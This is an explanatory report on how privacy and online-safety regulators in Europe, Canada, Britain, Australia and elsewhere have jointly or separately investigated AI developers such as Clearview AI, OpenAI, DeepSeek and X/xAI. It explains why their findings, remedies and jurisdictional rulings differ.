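# Joint and Parallel Investigations of AI Developers, and Why Regulators Reach Different Conclusions

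## How several regulators come to investigate one AI company

Since 2020, regulators in several countries have investigated the same AI companies over the same conduct and have often reached different results. The companies include Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; the Chinese developer DeepSeek; Meta; and the social network X together with xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. Some of these were joint investigations, in which two or more authorities share evidence and each decides under its own law. Others were parallel investigations, in which authorities separately investigate the same company or conduct, with or without exchanging information. The reasons for the different results are relevant to the larger problem of how national regulators can enforce rules on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) when the developers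 operate across borders.

Most of the regulators in these cases are privacy authorities, which enforce privacy or data protection law. The main such law in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers the European Economic Area (EEA), meaning the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

### One product, many laws

A developer in San Francisco can train a model on text from almost every country and then offer the model in almost all of them. Both the training and the offering give foreign regulators a basis for investigating the developer.

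When four Canadian privacy authorities, one federal and three provincial, investigated ChatGPT, OpenAI argued that Canadian law could not apply to anything it did before releasing the chatbot on 30 November 2022, because it had no office or staff in Canada before that date. In the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the four authorities rejected this argument because OpenAI had trained the model partly on the personal information of people in Canada and still held those datasets. Quebec's authority added that an invasion of privacy happens where the affected person lives. On that reasoning, a developer comes under a country's privacy law when it collects data about people there, possibly years before it has any customers in that country.

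The laws also cover different subjects. In January 2026, users of X were getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real people. *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) reports official action in at least eight countries. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, used the Online Safety Act. Both examined whether X had assessed the risks before it launched the feature. Canada's federal privacy commissioner examined whether X and xAI had valid consent to use people's data. In Brazil, the consumer protection agency, the privacy authority and the federal prosecutors issued a joint warning.

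Each of these bodies can generally investigate only what its own area of law covers. Online safety law covers how a service deals with illegal or harmful content, privacy law the use of personal information, consumer law the fairness and safety of what a company sells, and criminal law the acts a state punishes. The Canadian authorities knew that newspapers and writers were suing OpenAI for copying the same kind of web text, but they did not address the issue because copyright lay outside their statutes.

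### Where personal data enters a language model

In pre-training, the first of two main stages in building a language model, software splits vast amounts of text into tokens (words or parts of words) and repeatedly adjusts billions of numerical weights so the model gets better at predicting the next token. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early ChatGPT, more than 99 per cent of this text came from scraping, the automated collection of data from publicly accessible web pages, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI licensed the rest.

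The developer then fine-tunes the model. Human trainers write good answers for it to imitate and rank its replies from best to worst. The developer also trains it on a selection of users' conversations.

Personal data comes in at several points:

- **Collection.** Scraped pages include discussion forums and social media, where people mention illnesses, political views, their children and their neighbours. OpenAI launched its own web crawler, which site owners can block, only in August 2023, after it had gathered most of the public text for both models.
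- **Training.** The weights change in response to the text. OpenAI told the Canadian authorities that its models store no copies of what they learned from, and that making a trained model forget one person is not currently feasible. It puts the person's details on a blocklist for outputs instead, and filters them out of future training.
- **Output.** A model can repeat true information about someone, or make something up.
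- **Conversations and accounts.** Users type personal details into the chat, about themselves and about others. The company also holds names, contact details and internet addresses, which OpenAI said it does not use for training.

A regulator can accept one of these steps and object to another. If an authority orders a company to delete someone's data from a trained model, the company may be technically unable to comply without retraining the model.

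### Legal basis, consent and legitimate interests

Suppose a woman writes on a public patients' forum that she has epilepsy and that her brother drives her to work. A crawler copies the page, and a developer trains a model on it.

Under the GDPR, the developer needs a legal basis to use personal data at all. If it relied on consent, it would have to ask everyone whose data it uses, including people who never posted anything themselves. Nobody can do that for a large part of the web, so developers usually rely on legitimate interests instead. This basis allows them to use data without consent as long as the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the developer's interest in using it.

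*AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, the law firm William Fry's account of European regulators' preliminary views on ChatGPT, divides the test into three steps. First, the developer names its interest, which here is building a useful language model. Second, it shows that it needs the data for that purpose, which is doubtful if the model would learn as much from the post with the names masked. Third, it weighs its interest against the rights of the woman and her brother. She wrote for other patients and probably did not expect a chatbot company to read her post, which counts against the developer. Safeguards count in its favour, such as limiting what the crawler collects, excluding certain sources, and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. The regulators accepted that no one can examine every item in a dataset of this size, but the developer has to prove that its safeguards work. Because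 epilepsy is health information, the GDPR also requires an exception for sensitive data in addition to the legal basis.

Two competent authorities could read the same post and the same filter statistics and reach different conclusions, because much depends on judgement. Canadian privacy statutes start from consent, though some accept implied consent, which an organisation infers from circumstances and reasonable expectations.

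The European rule may soon become easier for developers. On 21 October 2026, the EU member states announced a common position on amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that their text would expressly allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests; many developers already rely on that reading, but its legality has been disputed. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the position also includes safeguards under which developers could train on sensitive data. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own position before February 2027.

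### Authorities that fine, order or recommend

Regulators differ greatly in what they can do after finding a breach. GDPR authorities have the broadest powers. They can warn or reprimand a company, order it to change a practice, ban the practice, and impose fines. *Data Protection Authority & you*, a guide by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which these authorities coordinate, gives the maximum fines. A company that uses data without a legal basis can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For lesser failings, such as skipping a required impact assessment, the limits are €10 million or 2 per cent.

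Canada's federal privacy commissioner can only make recommendations, while the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta can issue binding orders. If a company rejects the federal commissioner's conclusions, the dispute goes to court, which can take years. A dispute with Facebook, for example, was still awaiting judgment from the Supreme Court of Canada in May 2026.

Recommendations sometimes get results. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI disagreed with most of the Canadian findings but still promised a series of changes, with quarterly progress reports. However, OpenAI was negotiating with four authorities at once, three of which could issue orders, so it is hard to know what the federal office would have obtained alone.

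Some governments can also cut off a service. Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access after X introduced further safety measures.

### Forms of coordination, from tightest to loosest

The Canadian inquiry into ChatGPT began in April 2023 with a single complaint to the federal privacy commissioner's office. A month later, that office closed the complaint and opened a joint investigation with its counterparts in three provinces, to pool expertise and avoid duplicating work for themselves and OpenAI. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, the four authorities shared OpenAI's written submissions, interviews with its employees, tests of ChatGPT in the federal office's laboratory, and one preliminary report to which the company could reply. Each authority then decided under its own statute, and its decision binds OpenAI only as far as that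 statute allows.

A company can also challenge the regulators' authority to investigate jointly. OpenAI argued that British Columbia's law excludes whatever federal law covers, so the federal and provincial offices could not both have jurisdiction. The province's commissioner disagreed, and a recent ruling supported that position: British Columbia's Court of Appeal had confirmed the office's jurisdiction in another joint investigation.

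Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, one authority leads a cross-border case for all the others. *Article 56 Competence of the lead supervisory authority* (2016) gives this role to the authority of the country where the company has its main or only European establishment. For a company with several offices, the main establishment is usually the place where it decides why and how it uses personal data. Other authorities can keep a case that concerns only an establishment in their country or substantially affects only people there.

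Under the GDPR's cooperation rules, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman in *Chapter VII*, the lead authority must seek consensus with the other authorities and exchange all relevant information with them. It may also invite them into joint operations. It circulates a draft decision, and the others can object. If they cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute with a decision that binds them.

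A company with no establishment in the EEA cannot use the GDPR's one-stop-shop, which lets a company deal mainly with one lead privacy authority. It has to answer to the authority of every EEA country in which it is active, even if it appoints a local representative. OpenAI was in that position until it set up an Irish company in February 2024, and several national investigations that had started earlier stayed open afterwards.

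Because one slow authority can delay all the others, the EU has added procedural rules in *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2025), which applies from 2 April 2027. The lead authority will have time limits and must send the others an early summary of the key issues. If it extends its deadline and then misses it, an authority that has warned of an urgent need to protect people can more easily take provisional measures on its own territory. Missing the deadline otherwise has little consequence, because a late decision remains valid. Cases already open will largely continue under the old procedure.

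When no lead authority exists, privacy authorities can still share information through a taskforce, as the EDPB arranged for ChatGPT. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) describes the group's mandate as exchanging information about OpenAI, coordinating the authorities' public statements, and listing the issues that need a common approach. The taskforce does not decide cases. Its views were preliminary and left each authority free to reach its own conclusion, as PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) noted. Even so, the Canadian authorities cited the taskforce's report two years later when they rejected OpenAI's claim that its collection of personal data was merely "incidental".

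Under an **information-sharing agreement**, two or more authorities agree on how to pass each other evidence, often in a memorandum of understanding. Each authority still runs and decides its own case. The agreement cannot override a statute that requires a regulator to keep a company's documents secret. An Ofcom spokesperson told Jahangir that limits on information sharing affect the regulator's cooperation with its foreign counterparts. Secrecy rules are less of an obstacle within the EU, because the new procedural regulation requires an authority that receives confidential material to keep it confidential.

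Authorities can issue a joint statement of what they expect from companies without investigating anyone. Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy authorities did this in December 2023, when they adopted principles for generative AI. The principles are not binding and mostly describe what companies "should" do, but they derive from binding statutes, so a company that ignores them may be breaking the law. Any authority that wants to act still has to open its own case.

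**Uncoordinated parallel inquiries.** Several regulators may investigate the same company without coordinating. Each decides for its own territory, its decision is binding only where its own law applies, and no one is responsible for reconciling the results. The response to Grok in January 2026 came close to this. Online safety regulators had a common forum, the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, but it has no enforcement powers, and the regulators Jahangir asked about their contacts over Grok would not describe them in detail.

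### Four kinds of difference

When regulators "reach different conclusions" about a company, the phrase can cover four quite separate things.

Regulators may differ in their finding, which is their conclusion on whether the company broke the law. For example, two authorities applying the same legal article could disagree on whether the developer could rely on legitimate interests to train on a post about epilepsy.

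Regulators may agree that a company broke the law but differ on the remedy, which could be a recommendation, a commitment by the company, an order, a ban or a fine. All four Canadian authorities found that OpenAI had broken the law when it trained its early models. The federal office called the matter conditionally resolved, meaning that it will be settled if OpenAI keeps its commitments, while British Columbia and Alberta left theirs unresolved.

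Competence is a regulator's legal authority to act on a case. If the developer opens its European headquarters in Dublin, a French authority with a complaint about a forum post used in training may have to refer it to the Irish authority, whatever it thinks of the merits. A dispute over competence can end a case without anyone deciding whether the training was lawful.

Sometimes there is no decision to compare, because an inquiry is still running or an authority has closed it or left a question unanswered. The lack of a finding does not mean the company complied. Quebec's authority issued no finding on whether OpenAI had met its duties of openness and accuracy, and it gave the particular wording of Quebec's law as the reason, so the missing finding does not show whether ChatGPT was accurate.

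## Clearview AI: joint investigations with separate penalties

Privacy authorities investigated Clearview AI jointly before ChatGPT existed. Clearview is a private American company that sells facial recognition mainly to police forces and other government agencies. In 2020, four Canadian authorities opened one inquiry into the company, and the British and Australian authorities opened another. All six concluded that Clearview had broken their laws. British judges are still deciding whether the British authority had the power to act.

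### What Clearview collects and sells

Clearview's crawler searches public websites such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube for human faces and copies each image along with the page's title, link and description. Software then converts measurements of the face into a set of numbers, called a vector, which is similar for two photographs of the same person. A police officer who uploads a picture of a suspect receives the stored images with matching vectors and links to the pages they came from. According to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), Clearview keeps all this data indefinitely, and the database grew from about three billion images to 30 billion by 2023.

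Clearview collected its data in much the same way that developers gather training data for language models. In both cases, a company copies what people have put online, wherever they live and without asking them, and uses it for a purpose they did not have in mind. For this reason, the Canadian law firm BLG (2025) wondered whether the Canadian court rulings on Clearview would affect the ChatGPT investigation.

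After collecting photographs, Clearview stores each one as a separate record with a link to its source, and its customers pay to find one particular person. Deleting a record is therefore much easier than removing a person's data from a trained model. But each regulator ordered deletion only for people in its own territory, and Clearview's crawler collects photographs regardless of where people live, so it is difficult to know whose records to delete.

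### Britain and Australia: shared evidence, two decisions

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced their joint investigation on 9 July 2020. It covered Clearview's use of scraped data and biometrics, meaning bodily measurements that identify a person (OAIC, 2020). The two offices gathered evidence together but considered the outcomes separately (OAIC, 2021). Each also looked separately at how police forces in its own country had used the technology.

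Australia decided first, on 3 November 2021. In the OAIC's *Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy*, Commissioner Angelene Falk found that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and by unfair means. She also found that it had not taken reasonable steps to notify people, check the accuracy of what it disclosed, or set up procedures for complying with the law. She ordered the company to stop collecting faces from people in Australia and to destroy the images and vectors it already had. SecurityBrief Asia's *Australia's OAIC orders Clearview AI to delete all images of Australians* adds that Clearview had 90 days to comply and had to confirm in writing that it had done so. In August 2024 the OAIC announced that it would take no further action against the company for the time being.

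The British office could impose fines as well as issue orders. In November 2021 its commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, announced a provisional fine of more than £17 million. Her successor, John Edwards, reduced it to £7,552,800 in May 2022 after further assessment, according to Ropes & Gray's *Facial recognition* (2022). The ICO (2022) also ordered Clearview to stop obtaining and using UK residents' data from the public internet and to delete the data it already held. The joint investigation had ended before Denham announced the provisional fine, so the evidence from Australia cannot explain why the ICO, which set the amount on its own judgement, later cut the fine by more than half.

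### The British fine in the courts

Clearview appealed, arguing that British data protection law did not cover its activities. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears such appeals first, agreed and overturned the fine. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that the tribunal did so because Clearview offered its service only to police and national security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and to their contractors. The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, and the tribunal placed Clearview's work for foreign governments in that category.

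Three judges of the Upper Tribunal set this decision aside on 6 October 2025. According to the official summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), they held that the exclusion covers only activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves, and that a private company does not benefit from it simply because its customers are foreign police forces.

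The judges also interpreted the rule that applies the GDPR to a company with no office in Europe if its use of data relates to monitoring people's behaviour there. They held that a company may be monitoring people, even if no human watches them, when its software collects, sorts and stores their data so that someone can later use it to profile them. They held that the rule also applies if the company's data processing relates to monitoring by its customers.

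For developers of language models, this reading matters mostly before they launch a product. A foreign company that offers a chatbot to people in Britain comes under British law for that reason alone. Before the launch, the monitoring rule may be the only one that brings it under that law, and it is doubtful that scraping text to train a model, with no plan to profile anyone, counts as monitoring.

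The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine and the order were justified. But in December 2025 it gave Clearview permission to appeal first, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026) reports that Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business.

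The charity Privacy International intervened on the regulator's side. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) summarises its argument that only governments can claim the protection that governments enjoy. The charity added that Clearview does not claim this protection for its own activities, and so must lose if the court decides that the company itself monitors people. The court has not yet given judgment. More than four years after the fine, British courts have considered only whether the regulator had jurisdiction, not whether Clearview broke the law.

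### Canada: one report, three orders

The Canadian investigation began in early 2020, after media reports that Clearview was marketing its service in the country. The federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta privacy authorities published a joint report in February 2021, concluding that Clearview had violated the privacy laws of all four jurisdictions. The same four authorities later investigated ChatGPT.

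Clearview's main defence was that the photographs were public. Canadian privacy statutes allow companies to use some "publicly available" information without consent. One such source in British Columbia's regulation, for example, is a publication "including a magazine, book or newspaper". The authorities concluded that social media pages are not publications of this kind, because their content keeps changing and users have some control over it. They reasoned that people would lose that control if every public web page counted as a publication.

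The statutes separately require a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and the authorities found that Clearview had none. People had posted their pictures for social or professional reasons, and Clearview used them in ways that could lead to embarrassment, investigation or prosecution. Its database included children and exposed billions of people to the risk of misidentification or a data breach, although the vast majority would never have anything to do with a crime. Clearview replied that it was serving the public interest by helping the police. The authorities answered that it was selling a commercial service, regardless of how its customers used the results.

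The Canadian privacy commissioners recommended that Clearview stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting images of the faces of people in Canada and delete those it had. Clearview had already left the Canadian market in July 2020, during the investigation. It called the other recommendations unjustified and said it could not comply with them in any case.

The three provincial authorities then issued binding orders, which the federal commissioner cannot do, according to Mondaq's *Alberta court clarifies consent and publicly available information in Clearview AI decision*. British Columbia's commissioner adopted the whole joint report as part of his decision. He added that Clearview had agreed in an Illinois lawsuit to take steps to stop acquiring the faces of Illinois residents and to keep their data out of clients' searches. When he asked about doing the same for British Columbia, Clearview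 said it could not, without explaining why. His December 2021 order therefore requires the company to make "best efforts" to stop collecting British Columbians' data and to delete what it has, so that it must show him what it can do.

### Two provinces, two rulings on public photographs

Clearview challenged each provincial order in that province's courts. In May 2025, the Court of King's Bench of Alberta confirmed that Alberta's law applied to Clearview and accepted the commissioner's narrow reading of the "publicly available" exception (2025 ABKB 287). According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the court reasoned that the examples in the regulation limit the exception to publications of the same class, which generally have editors and are sold to the public.

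This narrow reading created a constitutional problem. If the exception leaves out most of the web, the law requires consent for nearly every use of personal information found there, including by ordinary search engines. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression, and the law firm Dentons notes that this can include scraping by a bot when it is part of a process that conveys meaning. The court concluded that the consent rules, combined with the narrow exception, restricted expression without sufficient justification. In *Privacy, internet scraping and Canadian privacy law*, Sookman (2025) interpreted the court's reasons to mean that search engines may freely gather and use what people publish about themselves.

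Clearview's victory on this point was limited. Dentons stresses that the purpose of any scraping must still be reasonable, and the authorities had found that Clearview lacked a reasonable purpose as well as consent. A developer that gathers public posts to train a model might therefore not need consent in Alberta, but it would still break the law if its purpose were unreasonable.

In British Columbia, where the regulation uses nearly the same words, Clearview lost in the Supreme Court in December 2024 and in the Court of Appeal on 18 February 2026. The appeal judges upheld the narrow reading, citing the Alberta ruling in support, and left the consent rules intact.

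The different arguments before the two courts explain much of the difference in outcome. Torys' *L'affaire Clearview en Alberta* (2025) lists three grounds of challenge in Alberta. The British Columbia Supreme Court had considered only two of them, whether the law applied to Clearview and what "publicly available" meant. The third was that the regime violated freedom of expression. In British Columbia, Clearview used the Charter only to argue for a broader reading of the exception, and the appeal judges held that the Charter can guide interpretation only when the text is ambiguous. They were also reviewing whether the commissioner's reading was reasonable, a less demanding test than whether it was the best one.

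The Court of Appeal for British Columbia dealt mainly with jurisdiction. Clearview argued that the province had no authority over a company that no longer did business there. The judges replied that a regulator can still issue orders about what a company did before it left, and that collecting facial images of people in the province was a sufficient connection for the period afterwards. Clearview had also argued that its crawler did not take location into account and could not exclude British Columbia. The court concluded from this that access to the province, as to everywhere else, was essential to the business.

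Clearview also warned that a single photograph of one resident would bring any company in the world under the province's law, and that companies would face competing sets of rules. The judges replied that this case concerned the systematic collection of billions of photographs. They answered the concern about competing rules by relying on an earlier securities case, in which the Supreme Court of Canada endorsed the view that overlapping regulators are "a feature, not a flaw".

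Clearview applied to the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal on 20 April 2026. The court's case file, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), showed no decision in early June. The Quebec case is further behind. According to the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*, the Court of Quebec partly granted Clearview's request for confidentiality in March 2025 but had not ruled on the order itself.

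### Fines in the European Union

Because Clearview had no establishment in the EEA, each country's authority proceeded alone. France's authority ordered the company to stop collecting data on people in France in December 2021. In March 2022, Italy's authority fined the company €20 million and banned collection, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The Greek authority fined Clearview €20 million in July 2022, the French authority €20 million that October, and the Dutch authority €30.5 million in September 2024.

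Clearview does not appear to have paid any of these fines. The French authority added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was complying with the earlier decision.

In the United States, much of the enforcement against Clearview has come through private lawsuits, but settlements can also be overturned. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a federal appeals court set aside a settlement between Clearview and people whose photographs it had used. The judges wanted a representative of the nationwide group to have agreed to a deal with such "meager" benefits.

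### The limits of shared evidence

The joint investigations gave several authorities a shared account of how Clearview worked. In Canada, the authorities also shared one set of reasons. British Columbia's commissioner relied on the joint report without adding to its analysis of consent and purpose, and two levels of court upheld the result.

However, Clearview did not deny that it scraped images of faces, or that they were personal information under Canadian law. It disputed whether each country's law applied to it, what that law exempted and, in Alberta, whether the law was constitutional. Evidence gathered with a foreign partner cannot settle these questions, and each authority had to defend its decision in its own courts. Scassa (2026) writes in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that Canada's joint investigations had been working quite well, but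 that Clearview's multiple court challenges revealed some difficulties.

Sharing evidence also did not make the orders easier to enforce against a company in another country. Clearview left the Canadian market while the four authorities were investigating, which suggests that an inquiry can affect a company's behaviour before regulators issue any order. But when Clearview leaves a market, it loses only its customers there and can go on collecting images of residents' faces.

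The Canadian rulings have been most useful to regulators in the next case, the investigation of ChatGPT. When OpenAI disputed the four authorities' jurisdiction, they cited the Clearview litigation. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta could point to a court decision that a company without an office in the province must still follow Alberta's privacy law if it does business there and collects residents' data. The "publicly available" exception also came up in the ChatGPT investigation.

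## The European taskforce on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI, like Clearview, had no establishment in the EEA when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so every national privacy authority there could investigate it. Italy's authority acted first, temporarily banning the chatbot on 30 March 2023. The EDPB set up a taskforce on 13 April.

By then other countries were considering their own measures. Sterling (2023), in *Europe Data Protection Board creates task force on ChatGPT*, reported that Germany's data protection commissioner thought Germany could follow Italy, and that Spain's authority would open a preliminary investigation. A source at one national authority told Reuters that member states hoped to align their policies, but that this would take time. The taskforce published its first findings 13 months later, after OpenAI had come under a lead authority in Ireland.

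### A forum without powers of its own

The EDPB specified the taskforce's mandate only on 16 January 2024, when it also decided to publish interim results. The taskforce exchanged information, but its most practical work was a common questionnaire for OpenAI, which it later annexed to its report. The Irish law firm Philip Lee describes the questionnaire as five pages of very detailed questions. Authorities that ask a company the same questions can compare its answers and see if they differ between countries.

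National authorities can demand such answers under the GDPR, but the taskforce had no power to demand them or to settle a disagreement among its members. Without a lead authority, there was also no draft decision to bring before the EDPB.

The European authorities published a shared reading of certain GDPR articles and left each national investigation to establish the facts, whereas the Canadian authorities investigating ChatGPT published one account of what OpenAI had done.

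### The report of 23 May 2024

The taskforce presented its views as a "common denominator" among the authorities. Its report divides the processing of personal data into five stages: collecting training data, pre-processing it (including filtering), training the model, handling prompts and producing answers, and training again on users' prompts. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* notes that OpenAI relied on legitimate interests for the scraping in the first stage. The taskforce did not rule this out, but it did not say in the report whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

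Even so, this part of the report mattered to the whole industry. Philip Lee points out that Meta, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also named legitimate interests as their legal basis, and called the report perhaps "more accepting than many were expecting".

The taskforce was stricter about sensitive data. Among other exceptions, the GDPR allows its use when people have "manifestly made public" the data themselves. As Philip Lee explains, the taskforce said the developer has to establish that the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the information accessible to the general public. The taskforce did not consider it enough that anyone can open the page.

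A woman who mentions her epilepsy on an open patients' forum may or may not have intended to make it public. If she also mentions her brother's depression, the exception cannot cover him because he has made nothing public himself. Since no one can check every scraped item, a developer can rarely show that the exception covers everything it has collected. In practice, the developer has to filter out sensitive data. The report does not specify how much can remain after filtering before the training becomes unlawful.

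On fairness, the taskforce anticipated that OpenAI might point to terms of use prohibiting users from entering certain personal data. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the taskforce's response that a company offering a chatbot to the public should assume that people will "sooner or later input personal data". The company remains responsible if the model then repeats that data to someone else. OpenAI had described how it meant to deal with this problem, but the taskforce had not yet examined its measures.

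The rules on informing people depend on where the data comes from. A developer does not have to notify everyone whose data it has scraped if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and the taskforce thought OpenAI might be able to use this exemption. The exemption does not cover prompts, because users provide them directly, so OpenAI must clearly tell users that it may train on what they type, even if they can opt out.

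The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, which is hard for a language model because it produces probable text that may be false. The taskforce acknowledged that OpenAI did not process data to supply accurate information about people. But users are likely to take the answers as fact, so OpenAI has to warn them that the text may be biased or made up. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quotes the taskforce's conclusion that such measures are useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". Developers can reduce the number of false statements, but the taskforce's report does not specify what would be sufficient or what error rate an authority would accept.

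A similar problem affects the right to have wrong data corrected. The taskforce noted that when OpenAI could not correct what ChatGPT generated about a person, it suggested erasure instead. The taskforce wanted OpenAI to make people's rights easier to exercise, and stated that companies cannot use technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR. Applied strictly, that rule would have made ChatGPT as it then worked very hard to defend, but the taskforce did not draw that conclusion.

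Coordination may have delayed some national decisions. Global Relay mentions reports that several authorities were waiting for the taskforce to finish and make recommendations. The taskforce gave them only preliminary views, which left open the central question of whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully.

### OpenAI's move to Ireland

OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, but the American company continued to provide ChatGPT to European users for most of the following year. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reports that OpenAI opened a Dublin office in September 2023. OpenAI later emailed users that the Irish company would become responsible for their data on 15 February 2024. On that day, Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EEA, and so became the lead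 authority.

ITPro saw OpenAI's decision to establish itself in Europe as an effort to reduce regulatory friction. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says the investigations and the taskforce helped push OpenAI to do this. Both explanations are plausible, since the more authorities investigate a company, the more it gains from having a single lead authority.

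In a footnote, the taskforce wrote that national authorities should hand their open cases to the new lead authority if the infringement was a lasting or repeated one. The footnote reflects the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019. According to JD Supra's summary of the opinion, the role of lead authority can pass to another authority until there is a final decision. If a company from outside the EEA sets up its first European establishment during an investigation, every pending proceeding moves to the authority of the country where the establishment is.

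The footnote was less clear about breaches that had already ended. A company that trains on personal data without a legal basis is in breach for as long as it continues. But if it misses the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data leak, the breach is arguably complete once the deadline passes. Italy's authority relied on this distinction when it sent Ireland its file on the continuing breaches and fined OpenAI €15 million for the ones it considered finished. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome, annulled that decision, holding that the whole case should have gone to Ireland.

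### What became of the national inquiries

By March 2026, the Italian decision was the only final one that any European authority had published on ChatGPT's launch period, according to an article from the Cross-Border Data Forum. Spain's authority had opened an investigation in spring 2023, and Poland's later opened one after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had made up biographical details about him. France's authority had received at least five complaints, and several German state authorities had opened inquiries. According to a recollection in the article, a representative of one national authority said shortly after the Italian fine that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently, but it had still not appeared more than a year later.

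OpenAI told the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma that several European authorities had sent their investigation files to the Irish authority, and submitted supporting documents. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the court treated the transfers as confirmation of its own reading of the rules. The Cross-Border Data Forum writes more cautiously that the footnote "may well have absorbed or frozen several national investigations". An authority that transfers its file leaves the Irish authority to decide whether there was a breach.

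The Austrian complaint also went to the Irish authority. The privacy campaign group noyb filed it in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said it could not correct the error. The Irish authority received the complaint in September 2024 and said in March 2025 that it was still handling it.

The *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes a smaller case from the Netherlands that was resolved. In June 2023, a Dutch user asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train any model, its legal basis for doing so, and the names of the companies that had supplied or received the data. Dissatisfied with the reply, the user complained to the Dutch authority in October. It transferred the complaint to Ireland in April 2024, and the Irish authority wrote to OpenAI almost six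 months later.

OpenAI then supplied the personal data it held on the user, along with information about its training methods and data retention policy. The user objected that OpenAI's system still did not make personal data easily accessible. OpenAI replied that its training data has no index linking text to particular people, so it can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but will miss other passages about the same person. It had not found the user's address. It also promised to filter the user's verified data out of future training and not to train on content from the user's account.

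The Irish authority asked the user to say if this was unsatisfactory. It heard nothing more, deemed the complaint resolved, and recorded the outcome on 9 May 2025, 19 months after the user first complained. Irish law treats a complaint resolved this way as withdrawn, so the authority made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The user got something from the procedure, but the request for OpenAI's legal basis raised the central question of the taskforce's report, and the settlement ended the complaint before the regulator answered it. If the Irish authority settles other complaints in the same way, individual users may obtain their data and a place on a filter list while the legality of the training remains undecided. The authority did seek a general answer separately, by asking the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which the Board adopted in December 2024.

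### DeepSeek and the wider taskforce

In January 2025, a chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EEA, so there was again no lead authority. It also stored users' data in China, which created a new difficulty. The GDPR allows companies to routinely send personal data out of the EEA only if it remains protected to an essentially equivalent standard, and the EU has never recognised China as meeting that standard.

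Italy again acted first. On 28 January its authority asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, from which sources and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The GDPR does apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and the authority considered the reply completely inadequate. On 30 January it ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before.

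Twelve days after the order, the EDPB met to discuss DeepSeek. The minutes of the *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025) show that other authorities were also looking into the company. One authority mentioned that noyb had filed several complaints about data transfers to companies in China. The members decided to extend the ChatGPT taskforce to AI enforcement in general and use it to coordinate on DeepSeek. They also agreed to create a "quick response team" for urgent and sensitive matters, which would not limit any authority's power to act.

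After the meeting, an EDPB spokesperson said, "Several DPAs (data protection authorities) have already started actions vis-a-vis DeepSeek" (The Star, *DeepSeek may face further regulatory actions, EU privacy watchdog says*, 2025). As in 2023, the Board had begun to coordinate authorities within two weeks of an Italian measure. The new team might help authorities exchange information sooner, but it did not change which of them could make decisions.

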